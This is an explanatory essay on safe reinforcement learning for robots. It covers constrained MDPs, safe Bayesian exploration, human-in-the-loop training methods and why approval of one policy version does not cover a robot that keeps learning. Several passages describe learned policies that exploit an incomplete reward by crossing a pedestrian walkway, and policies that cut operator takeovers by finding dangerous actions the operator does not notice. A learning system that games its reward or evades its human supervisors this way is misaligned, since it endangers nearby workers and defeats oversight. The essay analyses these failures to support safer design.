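A constrained Markov decision process counts harm separately instead of setting a price for it. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its situations, its actions, the probability of each next situation given the current situation and action, and the reward. The constrained version adds a cost c for harmful events and a limit d on the total. The learner looks for a policy that

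maximises E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where E is the average over all possible runs. Extra reward can no longer justify more harm than d. The shortcut through the pedestrian lane, with its 2% chance of contact, would break a limit of 0.01 however much time it saved.

A policy may still cause as many collisions as the constraint allows. If each collision has a cost of 1, the discount factor is 1 and d = 0.01, then a robot that has 100 collisions in 10,000 runs satisfies the constraint. At 500 loads a day, that is an average of five collisions a day. The constraint permits this because it limits only the average cost, to a level the designer chose.

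Discounting can make the real limit even looser than the stated one. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 200 of a run counts as only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. If all collisions happened that late, a discounted limit of 0.01 would allow them in about 7.5% of runs. The standard formulation applies the reward's discount to the cost as well, so a designer who follows it may not notice this.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) points out that limiting the average cost is not the same as limiting the probability of a collision. Over 1,000 runs, a robot that bumps a pallet ten times in one run has the same average as a robot that bumps it once in each of ten runs, but the second robot is ten times as likely to have a collision in any given run. Their method can instead require the robot to stay in safe states for a whole run with probability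 at least 1 − δ. This is closer to what a safety engineer would ask for, but someone still has to choose δ.

The usual algorithms also allow violations while they learn. Many of them multiply the cost by a weight, subtract the result from the reward, and raise the weight whenever the average cost is over the limit, so the weight rises only after the policy has broken the limit. Mestres and colleagues say that these methods generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning, even when the final policy satisfies it.

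Their alternative restricts each update. Let V₀(θ) be the average loss the learner wants to reduce, and let V₁(θ) ≤ 0 mean that the policy with parameters θ meets the safety requirement. The learner picks the change ξ that is closest to the steepest reduction in V₀ and satisfies

αV₁ + ∇V₁ᵀξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

The gradient ∇V₁ shows how safety changes with each parameter, and α and β are positive constants chosen by the designer. A policy well inside the limit has a large negative V₁, which leaves room for large changes. At the limit, V₁ = 0, and the update may move only in directions that do not reduce safety. If the learner started from a safe policy, knew V₁ and its gradient exactly, and took small enough steps, every later policy would also be safe.

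In practice, the learner must estimate both quantities from test runs. Suppose the factory accepts an additional error of one percentage point in the collision probability and a 1% chance that the estimates fail at any one update. The theorem's formula then requires about 120,000 runs per update. A tighter calculation for yes-or-no outcomes reduces this to about 30,000, which would take the loading robot 60 days at 500 loads a day. These figures cover only the estimate of V₁. The number of runs needed to estimate its gradient also grows with the number of policy parameters. The 1% chances of failure add up across updates, so after 100 updates the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

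It makes sense, then, that the practical versions learn in simulation. Mestres and colleagues trained policies there and transferred them without further training to a humanoid robot and a small drone, which flew between waypoints without collisions. They acknowledge that this implementation does not meet some of the theorem's assumptions. *PPO-EAL* (2026) also trains in simulation, with limits on speed, position, torque and contact force, and tests the result on a real gear-assembly task.

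*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) gives the clearest figures on how such limits transfer from simulation to reality. It constrains conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst outcomes. In 500 trials with a real wheeled robot, in a laboratory that matched the simulation, the success rate fell from 98.3% to 90.0%, but the safety rate barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%. This is encouraging, since the robot seems to have failed more often by not arriving than by getting dangerously close to things. But if the safety rate counts trials, four of the 500 were unsafe, which is compatible with a true unsafe rate anywhere between about 0.2% and 2%. The policy was also fixed before these trials, so they did not test learning in operation.

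### Exploring outwards from a safe start

Safe exploration methods are meant for learning on the real machine. They start from settings that engineers know to be safe and try new ones only when the data so far imply that these will be safe too. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, models the unknown relation between settings and results as a Gaussian process. This statistical model gives a best estimate μ(x) for every setting x and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them. The lower confidence bound is

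ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x)

with a factor β large enough that the true value lies above ℓ everywhere with high probability.

Suppose the loading robot tunes the speed at which it pushes a blank into the clamp. The safety score is the margin below a force limit of 60 N, and it must stay at or above h = 0. At 50 mm/s, the model estimates a margin of 24 N with a standard deviation of 2 N, so with β = 2 the lower bound is 20 N. SafeOpt also needs a Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which the score can change. It adds a new setting x′ to the safe set if, for some setting x already in the set,

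ℓ(x) − L · |x′ − x| ≥ h

If the margin can change by at most 2 N for each mm/s, then speeds up to 60 mm/s are safe to try. If a trial at 60 mm/s gives a lower bound of 12 N on the margin, the safe set extends to 66 mm/s. The steps get smaller as the margin shrinks. Within the safe set, the algorithm considers settings that might be the best and settings that might enlarge the set, and tests the one whose result is most uncertain.

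*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) reports what it describes as the first application of SafeOpt to a real robot. A small four-rotor drone tuned two numbers in its position controller while repeatedly moving one metre sideways. It had 10,000 combinations to choose from, including some that would certainly crash it. A variant of SafeOpt that determines the safe set directly from the confidence bounds found a fast, smooth controller in 30 experiments, none of which fell below the safety threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which uses the same kind of model without the safe set, would have started with an unstable controller. The safety threshold was a minimum level of flight performance, which assumed that an unstable drone performs badly. Performance is a less reliable measure of safety for a robot near people,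 because it can perform well and still be unsafe.

SafeOpt treats each trial as a separate experiment. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) explains that decisions in this setting do not change the state of the system, which allows simpler algorithms with stronger guarantees. A push into the clamp meets this condition if the robot resets afterwards, but driving along an aisle does not, because a turn that is harmless now can leave the robot with no safe option two seconds later.

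To handle sequences of actions, Berkenkamp and colleagues use a Lyapunov function, a stability certificate from control theory. This function v(x) is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, like the energy of a ball in a bowl. If every step lowers v throughout the region where v(x) ≤ c, a machine that starts in this region never leaves it and eventually reaches the target. A learned model can't give the exact next value of v, so the algorithm checks the upper confidence bound instead. It checks this bound at the points of a grid, with an extra margin to cover the gaps between them.

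The learning then proceeds in a loop:

1. The algorithm adjusts the policy and finds the largest region that passes the check.
2. It looks for the state and action, within that region, whose result is most uncertain and whose predicted next state remains inside.
3. The machine performs this action, with the current policy ready to bring it back.
4. The measurement improves the model, which usually allows a larger region in the next round.

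In a simulation, a learning algorithm controlled an inverted pendulum, starting from a model with the wrong mass and no friction. Over 50 measurements, it enlarged the safe region and improved a neural network policy, and the pendulum never fell over. A certificate like this is about whether the machine returns to a target. It would show that the loading robot's arm settles where it should after a disturbance, but not that the spot is clear of people.

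### Testing the assumptions

Berkenkamp and colleagues say that safe learning of this kind is impossible without assumptions. They assume that the dynamics have no sudden jumps, that the model's confidence bounds are correct, and that the initial policy is already safe in some small region. Each assumption is questionable on a factory floor.

The factor β determines whether the confidence bounds are correct, and the theoretically justified values are often so cautious that they prevent exploration. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every SafeOpt implementation they knew of used a convenient guess instead, such as 2, 3 or 4. They tested β = 2 on 100 artificial functions, with 10,000 data sets for each. On average, the true function left the bounds in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases, with wide variation between functions. They then ran SafeOpt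 10,000 times on one function, and 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting.

Both the drone and the pendulum experiments used β = 2. The drone experiment had no violations, but this does not refute the criticism because it was a single optimisation run. If runs failed as often as in the artificial test, about 71% of them would still contain no violation.

A valid β requires a bound on the norm of the unknown function, a number that reflects how sharply the function can vary. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers cannot yet reliably derive this bound from what they know about a machine. They propose to base safety only on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on measurement error, which both have a physical meaning. If the loading robot has a measured margin of 24 N at 50 mm/s, a sensor error of at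 most 3 N and L = 2, their method would clear speeds up to 60.5 mm/s without a statistical model.

This is an improvement, but L still has to be right. If the force could rise by 5 N for each mm/s, the trial at 60 mm/s might exceed the limit by as much as 30 N, even from a true margin of 20 N. Fiedler and colleagues (2024) note that engineers cannot solve this by estimating L on the machine, because the trials needed for the estimate would themselves have to be safe. Contact makes the problem worse, because a blank that arrives 3 mm off centre may slide into the clamp, while one that arrives 4 mm off hits the edge. An L large enough to cover that sudden change would hardly let the safe set grow.

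Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the norm from the data as they arrive. They generate many random functions that fit the measurements so far and choose a bound high enough to cover nearly all of them. The bound was too low in two of 200 artificial tests. On a real pendulum mounted on a rotating arm, their algorithm tuned two controller settings over 30 iterations, and every trial was safe.

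The method's guarantee is weaker than that result. With the settings used in the experiments, all trials will be safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and this bound holds with 99% confidence. A chance of up to 11% of at least one unsafe trial may be acceptable for a pendulum on a bench. The method also assumes that the unknown function resembles the random ones, and Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this replaces one piece of prior knowledge with another.

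The number of settings is a harder limit. The drone's 10,000 combinations came from 100 values for each of two settings, and six settings at the same resolution would give 10¹² combinations. In simulations with six and eight settings, Tokmak and colleagues found that SafeOpt hardly explored. Their version, which divides the space into small regions around tested points, improved performance. The stability check has the same problem, since an arm with six joints has six positions and six speeds to cover. No grid can cover the parameters of a modern policy network, but some jobs may not require tuning them all. In those simulations, the algorithm left a trained network unchanged and tuned only a small correction to its output. The loading robot could likewise tune its approach speed and grip force around a fixed policy.

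A safe starting point is the easiest assumption to meet, because the robot's approved policy at low speed can serve as one. But it may not stay safe. The original SafeOpt never removes a setting from the safe set, which is reasonable only if the relation between settings and results does not change. Once the rubber finger pads wear smooth, a grip force that passed in March may drop a blank in June. A robot that learns in service would have to retest old settings as well as new ones, and the standard guarantees do not cover this.

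### How real arms explore

The arms that learned by trial and error in the 2026 experiments used simpler precautions. Liu and colleagues recorded one demonstration and kept the arm close to it. When the arm strayed more than 2 cm from the relevant stretch of the path, a rule usually steered it back, unless that meant going backwards. If the arm got stuck near the object, it retreated to a safe point and replayed part of the recording. After eight minutes of training, the robot plugged in a USB connector in 50 of 50 attempts, compared with 20 of 50 for an earlier method that started from 20 demonstrations. After 35 minutes, it hung up a spoon in 50 of 50 attempts, compared with 0 of 50 for the earlier method. The objects stayed in the same positions throughout this comparison, so the scores show reliability in only one arrangement.

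Yin and colleagues had an operator ready to take over with a pedal during training, and limited learning to corrections added to a fixed policy learned by imitation. Across five tasks with a robot hand, the imitation policy alone succeeded in 70 of 130 test runs. Trial and error without takeovers raised this to 95, and the full method, including the takeover predictions, reached 122. The results come from one operator and one training run per task, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, although it appears in all five tasks.

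Both precautions are appealing largely because they need neither a smoothness constant nor a grid, but each protects only against hazards its designers anticipated. For example, a 2 cm corridor around a recorded path keeps the arm clear of a shelf that was there during the demonstration, but it doesn't protect a colleague who walks into the corridor.

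## Combining human examples with sensed outcomes in one learner

Keeping a robot arm within 2 cm of a recorded path is a crude way to use a demonstration to guide trial and error. Many recent systems combine the two more closely by training the same learner on demonstrations, corrections and rewards.

Human examples and sensed outcomes make up for each other's weaknesses. The clamp switch gives no reward until a load succeeds, so a robot that starts with random movements has no reward to learn from. If a load takes ten choices and random movement gets each right one time in five, the first success takes about ten million attempts on average, or over 50 years at 500 loads a day. One demonstration contains a complete success, so the robot can search near it. Outcomes let the robot become better than its teacher, which cloning alone does not. A robot that scores its own attempts can discover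 that the blank seats faster at an angle the worker never used.

The two sources can also disagree. Suppose the milling machine is on the far side of a painted walkway. The worker who teaches the robot always steers it round the end of the walkway, which takes 20 seconds, while driving straight across would take 12. At ten decisions a second, that is 200 steps against 120. With a reward of 1 for a seated blank and a discount of 0.99, the detour is worth 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, and the shortcut 0.99¹²⁰, or about 0.30. The shortcut would be worth more even if half the crossings failed to deliver a blank. The reward does not account for pedestrians, so the robot's final route depends on how the learner combines the two sources.

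### Demonstrations as data, as a target and as a starting point

One way to combine human examples with sensed outcomes is to put the demonstrations in the replay buffer, the store of past steps from which the learner draws training batches. Each entry holds a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions it did not choose, so it can use a worker's steps as readily as the robot's own.

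Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, showed that a standard algorithm needs only a few changes to learn from both demonstrations and new experience. Their method, RLPD (Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data), keeps the two in separate buffers and draws half of every batch from each. For example, 25 demonstrations of the 20-second load contain 5,000 steps, and two hours of practice add 72,000 of the robot's own. If all these steps were in a single buffer, a random batch would be about 6% demonstration. RLPD holds the share at 50%, so it draws each demonstrated step about 14 times as often as each of the robot's own.

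The other changes make the value estimates faster to learn and harder to inflate. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training physical robots, explains that RLPD performs several updates for every step the robot takes because robot time is scarce. RLPD also trains a group of value networks, ten by default, and applies layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each network. This caps every value estimate at a limit set by the size of the network's last layer of weights. Otherwise, the network can assign huge values to actions that nobody has tried, and the policy then learns to choose those actions. In a test on simulated robot hands with only 22 human demonstrations, RLPD beat earlier methods, but it made no progress when the normalisation was removed.

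All 30 tasks were simulated. Ball and colleagues found that results did not depend much on the exact share of demonstrations and that half was the best compromise. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) argues that a fixed share ignores how useful each step is, so the learner spends effort on redundant steps.

RLPD offers the walkway little protection. The demonstrations give the learner evidence that the detour yields 0.13, but it can still choose a route that yields more. Ball and colleagues deliberately left out any term that ties the policy to the demonstrations, which is why the method can also use poor ones. Each step the robot saves raises the value of a successful load by about 1%, so its path would tend to shorten, moving towards the edge of the walkway and then over it.

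Adding an imitation term to the loss ties the policy to the teacher explicitly. In a simple form, the learner minimises

L(θ) = −Q(s, π_θ(s)) + λ‖π_θ(s) − a*‖²

where a* is the teacher's action and the weight λ sets how much a departure from it costs. ConRFT, which *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes as combining behaviour cloning with Q-learning for high sample efficiency, belongs to this family.

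Let x be the fraction of the detour that the robot keeps, so that x = 1 is the teacher's path and x = 0 is straight across. If we simplify by treating the route as a single choice whose value falls linearly from 0.30 at x = 0 to 0.13 at x = 1, the loss is smallest at x = 1 − 0.083/λ. A weight of λ = 1 keeps about 92% of the detour, and a weight of λ = 0.1 keeps about 17%. Even a path that keeps 92% of the detour may clip the edge of the walkway, so averaging a safety rule with a preference for speed can break the rule.

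A third design freezes a policy learned by imitation and trains only a small correction on top of it, so the action is a = a_BC + Δ. This residual approach starts from the teacher's detour, and a penalty on the size of Δ discourages large departures at any one step. Small corrections can still add up, so limiting each one does not ensure that the whole path stays close to the detour. If the correction can shift the base by 1 cm per step, 50 steps in the same direction move it half a metre, unless the frozen policy steers it back.

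### HIL-SERL, the reference design

Interventions can serve as both example and experience. The system that later work most often builds on or compares itself with is HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built around RLPD. Training a new task goes as follows:

1. Engineers choose the cameras, crop the images to the area that matters and shrink them to 128 by 128 pixels.
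2. An operator steers the robot by hand to collect about 200 examples of a finished task and 1,000 of an unfinished one, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these supplies the reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
3. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into the demonstration buffer.
4. The robot practises. A separate learner process draws half of each batch from the demonstrations and half from practice, and periodically sends the robot an updated policy.
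5. The operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot is stuck or heading for trouble. The system stores the operator's steps in both buffers, and the robot's own steps only in the practice buffer.
6. The operator steps in often at first and less as the policy improves, until it stops getting better.

Luo and colleagues advise short, specific corrections. They warn against long interventions that carry the task through to success, because these inflate the value estimates early in training and make learning unstable. The reward classifier is only "greater than 95%" accurate. Even with a false positive rate of 1% per image and independent errors, 63% of 100-step runs would contain at least one false success. The team collected extra examples to remove such errors where they appeared.

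These results made the system a standard baseline. It learned 12 skills, including plugging a memory card into a motherboard, fitting a timing belt with two arms and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. It reached a 100% success rate on every skill, while cloned policies trained on the same amount of human data averaged about 50%, and 29% on the memory card. Average time per attempt fell from 9.6 to 5.4 seconds. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per skill, except for the timing belt, which took 6.

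That speed is useful at a workbench, but the same pressure that produces it also favours the shortcut across the walkway. The low-level controller limited how hard the arm could push on parts so that the algorithm could explore without breaking them, but it was not meant to keep the arm away from passers-by.

Suppose a worker supervises a loading robot that trains in this way and takes over whenever it turns into the walkway. Her steps back to the detour enter both buffers, filling the demonstration half with good examples. The robot's turn enters the practice buffer, but the value update estimates the worth of the next situation from the action the policy would take there, not from what the worker did. The takeover therefore does not count against turning into the walkway. The value of carrying on across remains an untested network estimate until the robot completes a crossing. If the worker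 looks away once and the robot gets through, the practice buffer gains a successful load in 12 seconds, which gives the learner real evidence for the shortcut.

### Reading more into a takeover

Much of the work from 2026 tries to extract more information from human interventions. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a flaw in how HIL-SERL assigns credit. When an operator rescues a run and it succeeds, the value update also credits the mistake that made the rescue necessary.

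Their method, PACT, looks for the mistake with a model of task progress. The model learns from demonstrations, on the assumption that progress rises evenly from 0 to 1. If its estimate drops before a takeover, PACT marks that stretch of the run as suspect and lowers the targets there:

target = r + γQ(s′, a′) − w · max(Q(s_h, a_robot) − Q(s_h, a_human), 0)

Here s_h is the situation at the takeover, and w grows towards 1 at the end of the suspect stretch. If the value network assigns 0.30 to the robot's action and 0.13 to the human's, the last suspect step loses 0.17, which is the advantage of the shortcut. A second term moves the policy towards the human's action and away from the robot's.

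PACT is built to catch fumbling, and it corrects the values only where estimated progress went backwards. A robot that drives straight across the walkway is getting closer to the machine, so the progress model would probably not flag the crossing. That would leave only the pull on the policy, whose strength the designer has to choose.

The system in Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treats a takeover as a statement of preference: in this situation, the human's action is better than the one the robot proposed. It adds to the policy's loss the term

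β(s) · (‖a − a_human‖ − ‖a − a_rejected‖)

which is small when the policy's action a is near the human's and far from the rejected one. The gate β(s) is a learned number between 0 and 1. At takeovers, its training target is σ(Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, a_policy)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, equal to 0.5 when the difference is zero. Elsewhere, training pushes the gate towards zero, so that guidance does not spread to situations where nobody intervened.

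Mo and colleagues describe a small version of the walkway problem. A robot arm has to press a bell from above, because a push from the side may tip it over. The policy trained without preferences moved quickly to make contact and often moved sideways near the bell, whereas the one trained with preferences approached more safely. On this task and two others, pushing a ball and moving a sandbag, they report high success rates with much less human effort than earlier methods required.

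The gate gives less weight to the human as the policy's own action gains value. At the walkway, the difference is 0.13 − 0.30 = −0.17, and the target is 0.46. Swapping the two values would make it 0.54. A conflict of this size therefore barely affects the gate, and the small effect it has favours the reward. Favouring the reward makes sense when a clumsy operator is correcting a robot that has become better at the task. It is a poor rule when the operator knows about a hazard that the reward leaves out, because that same reward then helps determine how much weight the operator gets.

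Teegavarapu and colleagues built Q-OIL after finding that human corrections are often inferior to the robot's eventual strategy. The method uses the corrections as hints about where to explore, adding a bonus to the reward for every step the human controls. With a single value network, the bonus would also raise the value of the steps before the takeover, and the robot would learn to get into trouble to earn it. Q-OIL prevents this with two networks. One learns the value of the task alone, and the other adds the bonus for the current step but takes all future value from the first.

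On two tasks that used two robot arms, Q-OIL started from a large pretrained policy and outperformed a method that combined reinforcement learning with cloning of the interventions. It put a bottle in a backpack pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while the other method never succeeded. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in seven of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the other method. With only ten attempts per method, the pouring result is weak evidence on its own.

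The bonus is designed to fade as interventions become rarer and make up less of the data, so that learning returns to the original reward. Teegavarapu and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the human's imperfect style should not limit the final policy. It is an advantage if the reward is complete. For the loading robot, however, the worker's influence shrinks as she intervenes less, while the incentive to take the shortcut stays just as strong. A weak imitation term on the interventions remains, but the calculation above suggests that a weak term preserves little.

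WHIRL, for which Yin and colleagues trained a takeover predictor, comes closest to handling the walkway well. The robot takes the detour at first, because WHIRL only adds corrections to a fixed cloned policy. If the worker has stopped the robot at the edge of the walkway several times, the penalty for a predicted takeover should apply before the robot crosses the line, even if the reward favours crossing.

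Their experiments also suggest that the prediction matters more than recording takeovers. With takeovers added but no predictor, the correction learner succeeded in 93 of 130 test runs, about the same as trial and error alone and far below the full system. But the penalty can reflect only what the operator reacts to. The operator's fixed rule covered only dropped objects and the edge of the workspace, so a robot that kept a firm grip while crossing a walkway inside its workspace would incur no penalty. Yin and colleagues also warn that the predictor reflects the habits of the person who supplied the labels and may need recalibration for a more or less cautious operator.

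### Automating the person who steps in

Supervision is expensive, so another group of methods replaces most human takeovers with automatic ones. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, train a model to detect when a robot has stopped making progress. It estimates the value V of the situation at each step and compares recent gains with an expected gain ε:

R = (1 − V) · Σᵢ γᵣⁱ (ε − ΔVₜ₋ᵢ)

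ΔV is the change in value over one step, and γᵣ gives older steps less weight. When R stays high, the system searches a memory of earlier interventions for a similar failure and a good situation that followed it. A recovery policy then steers the robot towards that situation.

R, which Deng and colleagues call a value-risk, is the risk of wasting time. Suppose the loading robot is halfway through its job, with V = 0.5, and the expected gain is 0.01 per step. It stops for one second, or ten steps, to let someone pass. If we ignore the lower weight of older steps, the lack of progress gives R = 0.5 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.05. A robot that cuts across the walkway and gains 0.02 per step has an R of zero or less. The trigger is therefore more likely to interrupt the robot that waits than the one that crosses.

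The successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), learns during training which of three controllers should act: the policy, a controller that returns the arm to a demonstrated path, or a program that runs prepared movements in sequence. Using either helper slightly reduces the reward, as does taking a long time. The system periodically runs the policy without help to test its progress. If the policy strays too far from the demonstrated path during this test, the next unassisted run is shorter. The test would detect the walkway shortcut, but its result affects only how much help the policy gets, not the reward.

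PACT and both versions of UniIntervene have published comparisons with HIL-SERL on five physical tasks each:

| Comparison | Success: HIL-SERL | Success: new method | Human control: HIL-SERL | Human control: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACT (Liu, Liu and colleagues) | 58.0% | 82.5% | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| UniIntervene (Deng and colleagues) | 81% | 88% | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| UniIntervene++ (Lin and colleagues) | 83.7% | 89.7% | 54.0% | 0.8% |

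PACT's advantage is the most convincing. Average training time also fell from 81 to 63 minutes, and success on the hardest task, an assembly, rose from 10% to 62.5%. UniIntervene's reported improvement of 8.6% is relative; the absolute difference is only seven successes in 100 test runs, which could be chance. Human control dropped sharply in all three comparisons.

HIL-SERL did much worse in these tests than in its developers' own. It inserted memory cards in every attempt when its developers, Luo and colleagues, tested it, but in 85% of attempts when Deng and colleagues did. The robots, operators and amount of training differed, and researchers rarely take as much care with a baseline as with the method they want to promote. Still, a factory that installs such a system should expect results closer to those in the table than to 100%.

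UniIntervene++ also adds the automatic helpers' steps to the demonstration buffer, alongside those of human operators. Half of each training batch then comes from this buffer, though machines may have produced much of its contents. Anyone who later reviews the loading robot's examples against the site's safety rules would need to know which steps a person chose.

### Training sessions and productive work

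Nearly all these papers describe learning "in the real world", by which they mean on physical hardware instead of in simulation. None of the robots was producing anything for a customer while it learned. HIL-SERL learned in supervised sessions, with an operator at the controls and either a script or a person resetting the scene after each attempt. PACT was trained in sessions of about 20 minutes to two hours per task. UniIntervene, its successor and OHP-RL each used a single arm on set tasks, with an operator ready to take over. WHIRL's sessions and Q-OIL's trials on physical arms were also supervised training.

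Most of the success rates also come from tests after training. For WHIRL, the operator disabled the takeover pedal and kept only an emergency stop, which made the test stricter than the training. These figures describe what the FAA calls a learned system, meaning a single fixed version. They show that the training method can produce a good policy in an afternoon, but they don't measure the intermediate policies that a robot learning in service would use around people. Early in training, those policies needed help for a large share of the time.

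RECAP, a method from the American company Physical Intelligence, comes closest to productive work. The company's *π*0.6* (2025) applies it to a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained policy that turns images and written instructions into movements. The company first trains the model by reinforcement learning on existing data. It then deploys the model on a task and collects both the robot's own attempts and human corrections. It uses these to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the policy would normally achieve from the same situation. The policy trains with this estimate as an extra input, so it learns to tell good actions from bad ones instead of copying them all.

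Physical Intelligence reports that the trained model folds laundry in real homes, assembles boxes and makes espresso on a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of jobs completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. These results come from a model that had already been trained, so they don't show that it can learn while serving customers. RECAP's cycle of collecting data and then fine-tuning could fit retrain-and-release if someone tested each version before releasing it.

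RECAP alone would not resolve the walkway conflict either. If its reward penalized time and the records contained a walkway crossing, the crossing would have a high advantage. The policy would learn to associate it with good performance unless the corrections or the reward marked it as bad.

### Why fewer takeovers can mislead

Most of these teams report falling human intervention as a sign of progress. Fewer interventions do lower labour costs, but they don't reliably show that a robot is safer, because the number of takeovers depends on what the operator notices and who else is correcting the robot, as well as on what the robot does.

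In an invented example, the robot gets stuck 30 times in 100 loads early in training and passes too close to a colleague twice. The operator catches 28 of the stalls and one close pass, making 29 takeovers in total. After a week of learning, the robot gets stuck only three times, but it has found the shortcut and passes too close ten times. The operator catches all three stalls but only four of the close passes, because the robot now moves smoothly. Takeovers have fallen by 76%, from 29 to 7, while close passes have risen fivefold. This mechanism fits the finding that people tend to step in when progress stalls.

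Yin and colleagues report their largest relative reduction in human control on a drawer-pulling task, where the operator controlled 1.8% of steps at the end of training with the takeover predictor and 11.3% without it. Because the operator followed the same rule throughout and task success also rose, this is good evidence that the robot needed fewer rescues of the kind the rule covers, but it is not evidence about other hazards. A policy trained to avoid takeovers can reduce this share either by avoiding danger or by finding dangerous actions that the operator does not react to, and the share alone does not show which happened.

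Automatic helpers make the share of human control even harder to interpret. On towel folding, Lin and colleagues report human control of 0.00% with UniIntervene++, but the other two controllers were available to correct the arm. A policy can therefore have a low share of human control and still need a lot of help. A low share also leaves the operator with almost nothing to do, which makes it harder to stay ready for the rare problem that only a person would notice.

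The same method can give very different rates of human control on similar tasks. Two of the comparisons above used HIL-SERL to wipe a whiteboard with the same model of robot arm, and both found that it succeeded in 85% of attempts. Deng and colleagues put human control at 30.5% and Lin and colleagues at 63.1%, although the two teams overlap. The operator, the set-up or the way of counting may explain the difference, but a measure that can double while success stays the same is too unstable to support a claim about safety.

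The loading robot's laser scanner could log the smallest distance to a person on every load, whether or not anyone intervened, and its position log could show every entry into the walkway. These more direct records would reveal the shortcut on the first day. But the learner could not determine from them whether the worker's detour is a safety rule or merely her habit, since both produce identical demonstrations. Someone at the factory has to supply that fact, as a penalty, a limit or a forbidden area, before the learner is allowed to put the reward ahead of the worker's example.

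## Why approval of one version does not cover what learning produces

Suppose an assessor approves the loading robot in March, after tests in which it always drove round the end of the walkway. By June, it has learned to drive straight across it. The certificate has not changed, but it is based on tests of a route that the robot no longer takes.

The argument against relying on the March approval in June has three premises:

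1. Approval rests on evidence about a particular behaviour.
2. Learning in operation changes that behaviour.
3. Nothing yet shows that the changed behaviour meets the same safety claims.

If all three premises hold, the approval does not cover the June robot. The robot may still be safe, perhaps even safer than it was in March, but the argument is about what anyone is entitled to claim about it. Each premise has exceptions.

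### What the evidence is about

In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe describes how civil aviation builds evidence for conventional software. Engineers analyse the hazards and write a specification that states the required output for each input. They trace every design step back to the requirements, then test the program and measure how much of its code the tests exercise. For the most critical software, the tests must produce every possible outcome of every decision in the code. Engineers repeat the safety analysis whenever they change the system.

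An engineer who edits conventional braking code can point to the altered lines and argue that the rest works as before. This argument isn't available for a neural network, because one update can shift all its parameters slightly. Goodloe adds that a large set of examples is often the only specification a learned function has. Tests that activate every neuron are easy to devise but provide little evidence that the network behaves correctly.

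In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel work through what approval evidence for one fixed network could look like. Their hypothetical system reads runway signs through an aircraft's camera, and they aim only for level D, a low assurance level for functions whose failure has minor effects. They train the network on simulated images, freeze its parameters before deployment and require an average detection precision above 95%. They reserve 30% of the 500 simulated images for the final test and add about 50 real frames from cockpit videos.

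They also treat the training data as part of the network's requirements, and review it for accuracy and consistency. Under this approach, a loading robot that adds today's corrections to its training data changes its own requirements along with its parameters. Their "learning process verification" phase consists of testing the trained network before engineers install it on the aircraft's hardware, so it too produces evidence about only one version.

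The first premise therefore fairly describes this kind of evidence. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) acknowledge the consequence that learning or adaptation in operation can invalidate an already accepted assurance case. They prefer to update the written argument between missions because its main purpose is to convince people.

### Hours without a failure

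Operating experience is evidence of a different kind, and it has the same problem. If harmful failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the assessor needs this probability to be at most 0.05, which gives

T ≥ ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ

A limit of one failure per million hours therefore takes about three million hours without a failure. One robot working day and night would need 342 years, and a fleet of 1,000 identical robots would need 125 days. Learning divides those hours among versions:

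| Arrangement | Failure-free hours per version | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 robots keep one policy for 125 days | 3,000,000 | below 1 per million hours |
| 1,000 robots share a policy that changes every night | 24,000 | below 1.25 per 10,000 hours |
| 200 robots each learn alone every night | 24 | below 1 per 8 hours |

In the last arrangement, the factory produces 73,000 versions a year.

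The second fleet's 125 nightly versions ran for three million hours in total without a failure, which supports the claim that their average failure rate was below one per million hours. But a fleet with 124 versions that never fail and one that fails 1.25 times per 10,000 hours would have the same 5% chance of a clean record as a fleet in which every version fails once per million hours. The hours are also evidence about tomorrow's version only if it resembles the earlier ones, and under the third premise nobody has shown that it does.

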